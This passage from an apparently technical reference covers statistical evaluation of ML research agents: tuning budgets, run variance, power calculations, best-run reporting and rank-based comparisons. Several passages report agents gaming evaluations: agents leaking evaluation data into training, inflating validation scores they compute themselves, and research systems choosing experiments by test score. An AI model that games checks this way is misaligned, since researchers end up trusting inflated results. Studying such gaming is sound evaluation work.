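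*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports new results under the self-tuning rules. Each of the 13 submissions had to use one configuration for nine tasks, including speech recognition, translation and image classification. Only the batch size could differ between tasks. An algorithm called Schedule-Free AdamW came first.

The second-place submission was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past updates to AdamW. But its settings introduced that average so slowly that the algorithm was in effect ordinary AdamW. Another submission that used the average as intended ranked lower. So well-tuned AdamW, the standard baseline, beat 11 of the other 12 submissions, many of which used newer algorithms.

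Even with published rules, the ranking depends on the organisers' choices. In the earlier competition, Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning and Schedule-Free AdamW under self-tuning, so the best algorithm depended on whether users could try several configurations. In the new results, Muon rises from sixth place to first if the targets are 12% easier. The software matters too, since PyTorch and JAX versions of the same algorithm reached the targets on different tasks.

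Submitters can also practise on the public tasks before they enter, and that work doesn't count toward the measured time. Running one submission once through all nine tasks can take up to about 111 hours on a machine with four GPUs.

The self-tuning rules would suit claims about research agents as a method. Organisers could give an agent and a classical optimiser the same unfamiliar tasks and count all the time each spends searching. The rules are less suitable for judging one finished network, because an agent usually designs a network for one task rather than nine.

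### Keeping a record of the effort

Researchers who can't equalise the tuning can at least report it. For each method, a useful record would include the number of configurations tried, the range of each setting, the compute used and the hours people spent. The AutoResearch-RL table has a column for the number of experiments, so readers can see that its human baseline had only one. The results of NAS-Bench-360, a benchmark for NAS methods, use the heading "Expert". Readers can't tell from that heading alone whether someone tried one configuration or a thousand.

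Wen and colleagues go further and publish their code, their training logs and the effect of each setting on the loss. A reader who suspects they treated AdamW unfairly can check whether its best learning rate was at the edge of the range they searched. If it was, a wider search might have improved the baseline.

The hardest tuning to record happens while someone develops a new method. Melis and colleagues' tuner improved the newer human design much less than the LSTM, and they think this is because the newer design's inventors had probably tuned it more thoroughly already. They call such extra tuning nearly unavoidable. It is also nearly unavoidable for agent developers when they revise their prompts.

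A count of trials also leaves out what people learned from earlier work. In the tabular study, the default random forest would count as one trial, but random search needed more than five trials to match it on average, because whoever chose the default already knew what tends to work. A record should therefore include where the starting settings came from as well as how many configurations each method tried.

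## How many runs are needed, and which run is reported

Two methods with equal budgets and equally careful tuning can change rank when someone runs them again. Whether that matters depends on the claim. One run is enough to show that a good model exists, because anyone can test the trained model on fresh data and then use it. But a reader who plans to use the agent on other data will get a new run, and needs to know how often the agent finds a good model.

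In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They combined three scaffolds with two language models and ran each of the six agents 52 times under fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules. The other 302 all improved on the starting program, so almost any single run would have shown that agents can improve it. Ranking the six agents was much harder, because runs of the same agent typically varied more than the six agents' averages did.

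### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token, but tiny rounding errors can still change the choice. These errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests.

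One changed token can alter the rest of an agent's run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 in which a coding agent had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The model's text was identical for the first 93 tokens, but then the agent searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. In the run with the narrower search, the agent put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other run succeeded. Across the paper's experiments, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the text.

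When an agent builds models, the final training adds its own randomness. The data split also matters, because a few unusual examples in the test set can favour one method. New seeds usually leave the split unchanged, so all the runs share its peculiarities. In the flight study, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the programs on other flights from that year. When the researchers applied the same programs to 2007 flights, only a third of the average improvement remained, which extra runs on the 2006 flights would not have revealed.

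An agent's search can contribute far more variation than the final training. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored programs by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a late flight above one that left on time. Retraining a finished program changed its AUC by about 0.0002, while the standard deviation between runs of the same agent was typically 0.0107. Their task used decision trees, which train almost deterministically, so the final training probably contributes more variation for neural networks.

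Grading can also add noise. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can make scientific programs run faster, and timings vary a little between measurements. Regrading the finished programs from GPT-6 Astra gave a standard deviation of 1.45 points, compared with 2.48 points between independent runs. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, so grading accounted for about a third of the total variance, but this share is very uncertain because there were only three independent runs.

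### Repeating the search or only the final training

Suppose a researcher runs n independent searches and trains the final model from each one m times with new seeds. Let σs be the standard deviation between searches and σt the standard deviation between trainings of the same model. The variance of the overall mean is

σs²/n + σt²/(nm)

The square root of this is the standard error, which measures how far the mean is likely to be from the method's true average. With σs = 3 points and σt = 1 point, the standard error is as follows.

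| Searches | Trainings per search | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 |

With only three searches, going from one final training per search to five barely lowers the standard error, which would still be 1.73 even with unlimited retraining. Ten searches with one training each give a much lower standard error and need 10 final trainings instead of 15.

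Retraining the final model therefore doesn't replace repeating the search, and confusing the two can make a result look much more certain than it is. If a researcher trains one discovered network ten times and the scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error is 0.32. That figure is correct for a claim about this network, but for a claim about the search method the standard error is 3.02, more than nine times as large. A reader who sees "ten seeds", as in some of the AgentNAS results, needs to check whether the researchers repeated the search or only the training.

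### The number of runs in a comparison

Suppose two methods have the same run-to-run standard deviation σ, and their true averages differ by δ. After n runs of each, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level calls the methods different if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons between equal methods. For the test to detect a real difference 80% of the time, known as 80% power, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

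n ≈ 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

With σ = 4 points and δ = 3 points, each method needs about 28 runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

An experiment with three runs per method, the number of seeds Ferreira and colleagues used, can reliably detect only differences of about 2.3σ, or 9 points in this example. The real limit is higher because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs. Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they find. With three runs per method, σ = 4 and a true difference of 3 points, the measured difference has to exceed 6.4 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true difference.

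A confidence interval shows this uncertainty directly. Researchers calculate a 95% interval in such a way that, over many repeated experiments, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For n runs with a measured standard deviation s, it is

mean ± t × s/√n

The multiplier t is large when there are few runs, to allow for the uncertainty in s. The following intervals apply when the measured standard deviation is 4 points.

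| Runs | t | 95% interval around the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 9.9 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ± 1.9 |

Many papers print a standard error after the ± sign instead, which makes the results look more precise. *MARS* (2026), for example, reports medal rates on MLE-bench from three runs. On medium-difficulty contests, AIDE won medals in 26.3% ± 3.0 of attempts with Gemini 3 Pro and 18.4% ± 2.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 95% interval for the higher rate is about 13% to 39%. The difference of 7.9 points has a standard error of 4.0, so we can't rule out from three runs that the two models are equally good on these contests.

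The same table gives AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro a valid-submission rate of 81.6% ± 0.0. The zero means that the three runs happened to have the same rate, and a fourth could easily differ. Three runs often understate the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation from three runs will be less than half the true one 22% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time for ten runs.

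In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they trained simulated robots with reinforcement learning. They ran each training method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On two tasks, the confidence intervals were wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had happened to agree. On average, though, the first few extra seeds narrowed the interval a great deal, from about ±90% of the mean with two seeds to ±40% with three and ±22% with five. These experiments involved no research agent, so they show only how much training itself can vary.

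### Evidence from repeated agent runs

The largest study of repeated agent runs concerns coding. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three language models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for 60,000 attempts. An agent's score is the percentage of problems it solves. The gap between a combination's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation.

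The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, so a new agent that beats an old one by 2 points in one run each may be no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. Both figures agree with the formula above.

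These numbers don't transfer directly to model building. A SWE-bench score averages 500 separate successes and failures, which cancels out much of the luck. Someone who builds one model for one dataset gets no such averaging.

The flight study is closer to that situation, and its results are worse. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the agents using every possible set of three runs from each. When two agents shared a language model and differed only in their scaffold, the agent with the lower average over all its runs came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons. Detecting the largest difference between two scaffolds would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the language model.

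Larger differences needed fewer runs. Replacing a small language model with a bigger one from the same family raised the average AUC by 0.0091, a difference that about 21 runs per model would usually detect. But with only one run of each, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time. These results come from one task on tabular data, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

For a wider range of model-building tasks, the best evidence comes from Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. Because results on MLE-bench varied so much, they used only its 22 easier contests and ran their agents 20 times on each. Their best agent won a medal in 47.7% of attempts, compared with 39.6% for the previous best. Over 440 attempts, run-to-run variation gives a medal rate near 45% a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points. With three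 runs per contest, the standard error could be as high as 6.1 points, and an eight-point lead would be unconvincing. Toledo and colleagues make a similar point about R&D-Agent, a competing system whose published results used at most six seeds.

They also ran AIDE with the language model o1-preview on their own infrastructure, where its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with the published 35.2%. That gap is larger than the gain from their new agent. If they had compared their agent with the published figure, part of its apparent advantage would have come from the infrastructure, no matter how many runs they did.

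### Comparing methods task by task

Some tasks are harder than others for every method. If two agents attempt the same tasks, taking the difference between their scores on each task removes the effect of this shared difficulty. With n tasks, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the n differences divided by √n.

Suppose one agent scores 90, 70, 50, 80 and 60 on five tasks, and another scores 88, 67, 49, 76 and 58. The differences are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2, with a mean of 2.4 and a standard error of 0.5. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 3.8, which excludes zero, so the first agent is clearly ahead. Treating the scores as two unrelated groups would give a standard error of 9.8, too large to distinguish a 2.4-point lead from chance.

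This only works if both agents face the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one system would have received a modified copy of the code and the other the original. The task names matched, but differences in their results would have combined the effect of the system with that of the modification.

Pairing also can't make up for a lucky run. In another of Jarmak's coding experiments, one configuration led another by 0.054 over five tasks, entirely because of a difference of 0.300 on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the average lead had shrunk to 0.0035. Comparing the results task by task showed where the lead came from, but it took repeated runs to tell that it was luck.

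Significance tests on test examples have the same limitation. They can show that two trained models differ, but not that the methods used to train them differ. Jarmak cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared single runs of two identical systems. In some settings, up to 26% of these comparisons showed a difference between the trained models that was significant at the 5% level, even though the method was the same.

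With a fixed number of runs, researchers have to choose between more tasks and more runs per task. Suppose the true difference between two agents has a standard deviation of 6 points across tasks, and run-to-run luck adds another 6 points to each measured difference. With 100 runs per agent, 20 tasks with five runs each give a standard error of

√(6²/20 + 6²/100) ≈ 1.5 points

A hundred tasks with one run each give 0.85 points. One run per task can therefore be the better design for estimating an average over many tasks, if those tasks represent the ones readers care about, but it is a poor way to decide which agent is better on a particular task.

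In an earlier version of *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times on all 32 tasks. Repeated scores on a single task had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 points, depending on the agent, but the average over all tasks varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. In the current version, 16 agents had one scored run per task. Paired intervals based on the variation between tasks separated only 64 of the 120 pairs of agents. Those intervals leave out run-to-run variation, and including it would probably reduce the number of pairs that can be separated.

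### Reporting the best of several runs

A method's best result improves with the number of runs, as on RE-Bench. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. With a standard deviation of 4 points, reporting the best of ten runs adds about 6 points. If a baseline had only one run, an agent no better than the baseline would appear to lead by that amount.

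Picking the best run is reasonable for someone who wants a good model and can run the agent several times. In the flight study, agents could use a labelled evaluation set while they worked, but they could not see a separate set of a million flights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the best program on the evaluation set and scored it on the hidden flights. The median AUC of the chosen program was 0.0081 higher with three attempts than with one, and 0.0136 higher with ten. A few attempts therefore helped produce a better model, though they were far too few to rank the agents.

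The highest-scoring run can also be the least trustworthy. In the flight study, ten runs broke the rules, and they included the seven with the highest scores. In some, the agent had added the evaluation data to its training data, and in others it had calculated features from the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. Removing all ten lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the spread between the agents' averages. Anyone who picks a winner by score should therefore check the code first.

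Coding benchmarks have names for two other ways of summarising repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that succeeded in four of ten runs has a pass@1 of 40%, a pass@3 of 83% and a pass^3 of 3%. Bjarnason and colleagues report a similar spread for a real agent, which solved 34.4% of problems in one attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five and 15.5% in all five. The high figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. In model building, people usually have to rely on the validation score for that.

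The median run is less flattering than the best run but can still differ from the mean. In the earlier version of *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues reported the median of three runs on each task. The weakest agent scored 9.8% by the median and 11.8% by the mean. This may be because an agent that succeeds in only one of three runs gets no credit from the median. For a claim about the average run, researchers should report the mean and include failed runs.

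### Choosing by validation score or test score

Choosing the best run by its test score inflates that score, just as choosing by validation score inflates the validation score. How much it is inflated depends on the test set. Suppose ten runs produce models whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points around 80%, and the test set has 100 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a random error of about 4 points, and the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 7.7 points above the average, but only 2.8 of those points reflect a better model, and the other 4.9 are due to luck.

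With a separate validation set of 100 examples, the researcher would on average choose an equally good model, and its test score would have no upward bias. With 10,000 test examples, the error from choosing by test score would fall below 0.1 points. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka got almost the same results whether they chose by evaluation score or by hidden score because the random error on a million flights was about a twentieth of the spread between runs.

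An agent makes this kind of choice many times within a single run. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the risk that, after many rounds, the agent has adapted to the validation examples without finding a model that works better on new data.

Toledo and colleagues observed this on MLE-bench. Over 24 hours, AIDE's medal rate kept rising on validation scores but levelled off and then fell slightly on the test data. In their experiments mentioned earlier, choosing the final program by test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. For agents with more elaborate search methods, this gained as much as using test scores throughout the search. For agents that always built on the best program so far, it gained more than 60% as much. Most of the loss therefore came from submitting the wrong program when the agent had already written a better one.

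Better selection probably can't recover all 9 to 13 points, because the best test score is partly due to luck on the test examples. Toledo and colleagues gained about 10 points by taking the three programs with the highest validation scores and counting the one that did best on the test. That gain also depends on the test answers, and a comparison would be unfair if one agent could submit three programs and another only one.

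Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the gap partly on agents that calculate their own validation scores and find ways to inflate them, and partly on using the same examples to guide the search and pick the winner. They therefore reserve separate data for the final choice and keep the scoring outside the agent's control. In an April 2026 version of their work, they report that their agent's average percentile rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72 hours. The longer search didn't lead to the decline seen with AIDE, although the agents differ in other ways too.

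Some automated research systems use test scores to decide which experiment to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that run experiments and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each system, they took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The table shows how often each system picked the experiments at the two extremes in 200 trials per condition.

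| Training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 often let them override everything else. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates published results, because real test and validation scores rarely disagree so completely. Both systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle test data better.

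Readers can't easily detect this kind of selection from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues used a language model to identify papers with one of four faults, including selection by test score. Half the papers had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% when also given the code and the logs of all the experiments.

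### Cheaper designs for expensive runs

Running each of two methods 28 times on a single task, with 24 hours on one GPU per run, takes 1,344 GPU-hours. In the study by Toledo and colleagues, the 440 attempts for each agent could take up to 10,560 GPU-hours. Few teams have enough compute to do this for every comparison, but they can make better use of the runs they have.

The formula for searches and retrainings helps to divide a fixed budget. If a search costs Cs and one training of the final model costs Ct, the best number of trainings per search is

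m = (σt/σs) × √(Cs/Ct)

If the standard deviation is σs = 3 between searches and σt = 1 between trainings of the same final model, and a search costs as much as 50 trainings, the best number of trainings per search, m, is about 2.4. For the same money, two trainings per search would reduce the variance by only about 3% compared with one, so a team can usually train each final model once and spend the rest of its budget on new searches.

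Giving every run a new training seed, data order and split also saves compute compared with studying each source of chance in a separate experiment. Jarmak cites work by Bouthillier and colleagues in which varying many sources together gave nearly as good an estimate as handling each one separately, with about 51 times less compute. Researchers can also compare two methods in pairs if matching runs use the same splits and task order.

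Planning the number of runs requires an estimate of σ, and a bad estimate can make that number wrong. Jarmak repeats a recommendation from reinforcement-learning research to estimate σ from at least 20 pilot runs. When each run takes a day, that may take longer than the whole comparison. A team could instead make the pilot runs on a few shorter tasks, but σ may be different on the longer ones, so the team should plan for a larger σ than the pilot runs indicate.

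Starting with a few runs and adding more until the difference becomes significant produces too many false discoveries. If a team checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result that passes the 5% test, two equally good methods will appear different about 14% of the time. A team that wants to be able to stop early can use a stricter threshold at each check, as long as it chooses the thresholds and the maximum number of runs before it starts.

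## What average ranks and highlighted tables show and hide

A comparison over 20 tasks produces 20 results per method. Many papers reduce these to one average rank per method and also print the full table with the best result on each task in bold. Both conventions lose information, and the choice of summary can change which method seems to win.

### Why researchers use ranks

A plain mean only makes sense if the results can meaningfully be added together. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) warned that error rates from different fields may not be comparable, in which case their average means nothing. The problem is worse when the units differ. Suppose method A has an error of 20% on images and 3 millimetres on rainfall forecasts, while method B has 22% and 2 millimetres. The averages are 11.5 for A and 12 for B, so A seems better. Recording the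 rainfall error in tenths of a millimetre changes the averages to 25 and 21, so B seems better.

A single task can also decide which method has the better mean. If a method's error is 1 point lower than its competitor's on nine tasks and 30 points higher on the tenth, its mean error is 2.1 points higher. Demšar accepts that some people want the bad result to count this much, but argues that we usually prefer methods that do well on as many problems as possible. A mean is also reasonable when the tasks are closely related, such as diagnosing one disease with data from several hospitals.

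Average ranks don't depend on the units each task is scored in, and a very bad result on one task counts against a method no more than any other last place. Tied methods each get the average of the places they occupy, so two methods tied for second place each get 2.5.

Topping a ranked table by excelling at a few tasks is also hard. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put that model first overall, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median model needed 13 tasks to come first by mean score and 22 by mean win rate, the average share of competitors that a model beats on a task. Without ties, mean win rate puts models in the same order as average rank. On MMLU, which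 has exam questions in 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and 44.5 subjects.

### Testing whether average ranks differ

Some differences in average rank will arise by luck. Demšar recommends checking first with the Friedman test, which asks whether the ranks are more uneven than chance would explain if all the methods were equally good. For k methods and N tasks, with average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the test statistic is

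χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

It is zero when all the average ranks are equal and grows as they spread out. If it is large enough, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs of methods that differ. It calls two methods different if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The value of q rises with the number of methods, because having more methods means more pairs to compare, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. The table gives critical differences at the 5% level.

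| Methods | q | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.960 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.569 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 2.850 | 2.38 | 1.69 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 3.164 | 4.28 | 3.03 | 1.92 |

With ten methods and ten tasks, the test would find a difference between a method that places second on average and another method only if the other placed sixth or seventh on average, or lower.

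The invented table near the start of this reference gave average ranks over four tasks of 1.50 for the agent, 2.25 for the NAS method, 2.50 for the expert model and 3.75 for the default network. The Friedman statistic is 6.3, below the 7.8 needed for significance with so few tasks. With only four tasks, even the agent's lead of 2.25 over the default network would fall short of the critical difference of 2.35, although the agent beat that network on every task.

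Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. The version with default settings had an average rank of 3.14. Tuning the setting m gave 2.00, tuning cf gave 2.89, and tuning both gave 1.96. The Friedman test found a significant difference among the versions, but the largest gap between two average ranks was 1.18, below the critical difference of 1.25, so the tests could not identify which versions differed.

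Part of the difficulty is that the Nemenyi test corrects for comparisons between all six pairs of versions. Checking only whether tuning beats the default takes three comparisons. The Bonferroni-Dunn test corrects for just those three and has a critical difference of 1.17, so the version with both settings tuned is then significantly better than the default. Demšar recommends this narrower test when researchers only want to know whether a new method beats existing ones, as they usually do with a research agent. They have to choose it before they see the results. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, later described more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

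*Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out that a significant result may not carry over to other tasks. The test assumes the tasks are a random sample from a larger collection, but researchers choose benchmarks because they are available and often develop their methods on the same benchmarks.

### How an extra method can change the winner

A method's rank also depends on which competitors are in the table. In this example, A beats B on three of five tasks. Someone then adds a copy of B that is one point worse on every task.

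| Method | Accuracy on tasks 1 to 3 | Accuracy on tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank without the copy | Average rank with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Copy of B | 74% | 74% | | 2.6 |

Adding a copy of method B that never beats B can reverse the order of methods A and B by average rank, although neither method's accuracy changes. Without ties, a method's average rank is 1 plus the share of tasks it loses to each competitor. Before the copy is added, A loses 40% of tasks to B and B loses 60% to A, so A leads by 1.4 to 1.6. A loses the same 40% to the copy, so its average rank becomes 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. B never loses to the copy, so it stays at 1.6 and now leads.

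An added method changes the gap between A and B only on tasks where it finishes between them. Here it does so on two of the five tasks, which changes the gap by 0.4. One added method can change the gap by at most one full rank, so it can't reverse a lead larger than that. Several methods that finish between A and B can change the gap by more.

The choice of methods in a comparison can inflate a new system's lead in average rank, even when nobody intends to mislead. Papers about a new system often include weaker versions of it, for instance with one component removed, to show what each part contributes. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) notes that these versions widen the new system's lead over an older method. When the new system wins a task, its weaker versions may also beat the older method and push it several places down, but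 when the older method wins, the new system still finishes second because its weaker versions rank below it.

The Nemenyi test's result for two methods can also depend on which other methods are included. Benavoli and colleagues constructed a case in which two methods each win ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so there is no reason to prefer either. After they added three other methods, the average ranks of the original two were 2.5 and 4.0, a significant difference under the test. In another case, the three added methods were far better than the original two. A direct comparison would have detected the real difference between the original two 94% of the time, but the Nemenyi test detected it less than 5% of the time, because its threshold rises with the number of methods.

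They found the same instability with real results from seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes, a more elaborate version, in tables that each included a different pair of the other five classifiers. The difference between the two was significant in only seven of the ten possible tables.

Which of two methods has the better average rank can also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) showed this in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, using published accuracies of time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. InceptionTime, a neural network, had a better average rank than DrCIF, which analyses intervals within each series, but the difference wasn't significant. When the researchers replaced ResNet, a weaker neural network, with STSF, a weaker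 interval method, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime and the difference became significant. They got the same kind of reversal between DrCIF and a third classifier, TS-CHIEF, by replacing a weakened version of TS-CHIEF with a weakened version of DrCIF.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues picked these examples to show that a reversal is possible, so we can't use them to estimate how often it happens in ordinary papers. But anyone with a paper's full results can check for a reversal by removing the variants and recalculating the ranks.

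### What ranks do with large and small wins

Ranks also ignore the size of a win. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe a method that loses narrowly to its competitor on 90% of tasks and wins by a lot on the other 10%. Many people would choose this method, but its average rank in a direct comparison would be 1.9, against 1.1 for its competitor.

This matters for research agents because they may be used to look for rare large improvements. A lab that can test the agent's model before using it loses little when that model narrowly fails to beat the existing one, because it can keep the old model and use the agent's only when it is better. A company that has to use whatever the agent produces would care more about how often the agent's model is worse, so the average rank would be more useful to it.

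### What bold and underlined results leave out

A table of individual results shows how large each win is, but readers often look only at the highlighting, which is the same for a narrow win as for a large one.

The difference may also easily be small enough to be due to chance. Ko and colleagues tested MLE-World, a small language model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, so that an agent can compare candidate programs without running them all. They tried five policies for using these predictions, with three runs on each of 17 Kaggle contests. Their table bolds the UCB policy, whose mean percentile of 52.1 ± 0.8 is just above Sequential's 51.3 ± 5.7. The ± figures are standard errors, so if the two means are independent, their difference of 0.8 has a standard error of about 5.8.

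The winner also changed between experiments. When the agent ran only the programs whose predictions were uncertain or that seemed to set a new best score, Sequential came first with 55.4 and UCB fell to 51.1. In an earlier set of eight-hour runs, a third policy, Fusion, had the highest mean. Ko and colleagues print the standard errors and describe the results as observed means, so a careful reader can judge the results, but the bold type makes them look clearer than they are.

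Some researchers respond by counting a win only if it is statistically significant on that task. Demšar shows why this is a mistake by imagining a comparison on 1,000 datasets in which one method is better every time but never significantly so. It is better to test the pattern of wins across all the tasks, because luck could explain any one of these wins but not all 1,000.

Highlighting can also credit one agent with the wins of several entries. Suppose a table has a single baseline and two versions of an agent, built on different language models, and all three are equally good. If chance affects each entry independently, each will be best on about a third of the tasks, so the agent will have the bold result on about two thirds of them. On 12 tasks, the paper could report that its agent won eight. But someone who uses the agent has to pick one version in advance, and that version would beat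 the baseline only half the time. If the table also highlights second place, the two versions can take both places on a task, leaving a baseline that was barely behind with no highlighting.

A column for the best of several baselines has the opposite effect. In the invented table, the best baseline results were 19.5 and 8.0 from the expert model and 35.0 and 6.2 from the NAS method. The agent beat each of these baselines on three of the four tasks, but it beat the combined column on only two. If five baselines were each as good as the agent, the best of them would beat the agent on about five tasks in six.

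A combined column is the right standard for a result claim, since the strongest known model may differ from task to task. It is too strict for a method claim, because nobody could get its results without running every baseline and knowing which one to keep.

A method may also appear in bold only because the table leaves out a better one. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examined benchmarks for finding the cause of failures in large software systems. On one of them, PetShop, the most accurate method was the benchmark's own simple baseline, which beat all but one of the published methods by more than chance would explain. A table of only published methods would therefore highlight one that scored lower than the baseline. The study also compared 98 pairs of methods and found that 27 changed order from one part of a benchmark to another, although confidence intervals supported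 only eight of these reversals.

### Averages of normalised scores

The most common alternative to ranks is to average normalised scores, where 0 is the starting solution's score and 1 is the reference's. This keeps the size of each win and removes the units. Unlike a rank, a normalised score doesn't depend on which other methods are in the table, as long as the starting solution and reference stay fixed.

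The weakness of this score is that it divides by the gap between start and reference, so a small gap can produce very large scores. If the start is 90.0% accuracy and the reference 90.5%, an agent that reaches 92.0% scores 4. If a second measurement of the starting solution gives 90.2%, the same agent scores 6, even though a difference of 0.2 points is well within the noise of many test sets.

For example, agent C might score 4.0 on one of ten tasks and 0.5 on the other nine, while agent D scores 0.8 on all ten.

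| Summary | Agent C | Agent D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.80 | C |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.80 | D |
| Interquartile mean | 0.50 | 0.80 | D |
| Average rank | 1.9 | 1.1 | D |
| Average shortfall below 1 (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.20 | D |
| Tasks with a score of at least 1 | 10% | 0% | C |

C leads on the mean because of one task. In MLRC-Bench, too, one task, rainfall prediction, supplied two thirds of the best agent's total score. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that a few tasks also dominated the normalised means in research on game-playing programs, and that methods ranked differently depending on the summary used. They proposed several replacements.

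The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. With ten tasks and four runs each, it uses the middle 20 of the 40 scores. A single extreme score can't move it much, and it uses more of the data than the median does. But it drops agent C's result of 4.0. That is an improvement if the result is an artefact of a small gap, but if C solved a problem that no one else had solved, it removes the most interesting result in the experiment. The interquartile mean also hides how badly an agent fails. If an agent fails on a fifth of its runs, the scores for those runs could be much lower without changing the mean.

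The shortfall below 1, which Agarwal and colleagues call the optimality gap, measures how far each score falls below the reference and counts any score above it as a shortfall of zero. This limits the effect of a score of 4.0 while still penalising failures. But it ignores how far a score exceeds the reference, so it would be a poor way to compare agents that regularly do better than human experts.

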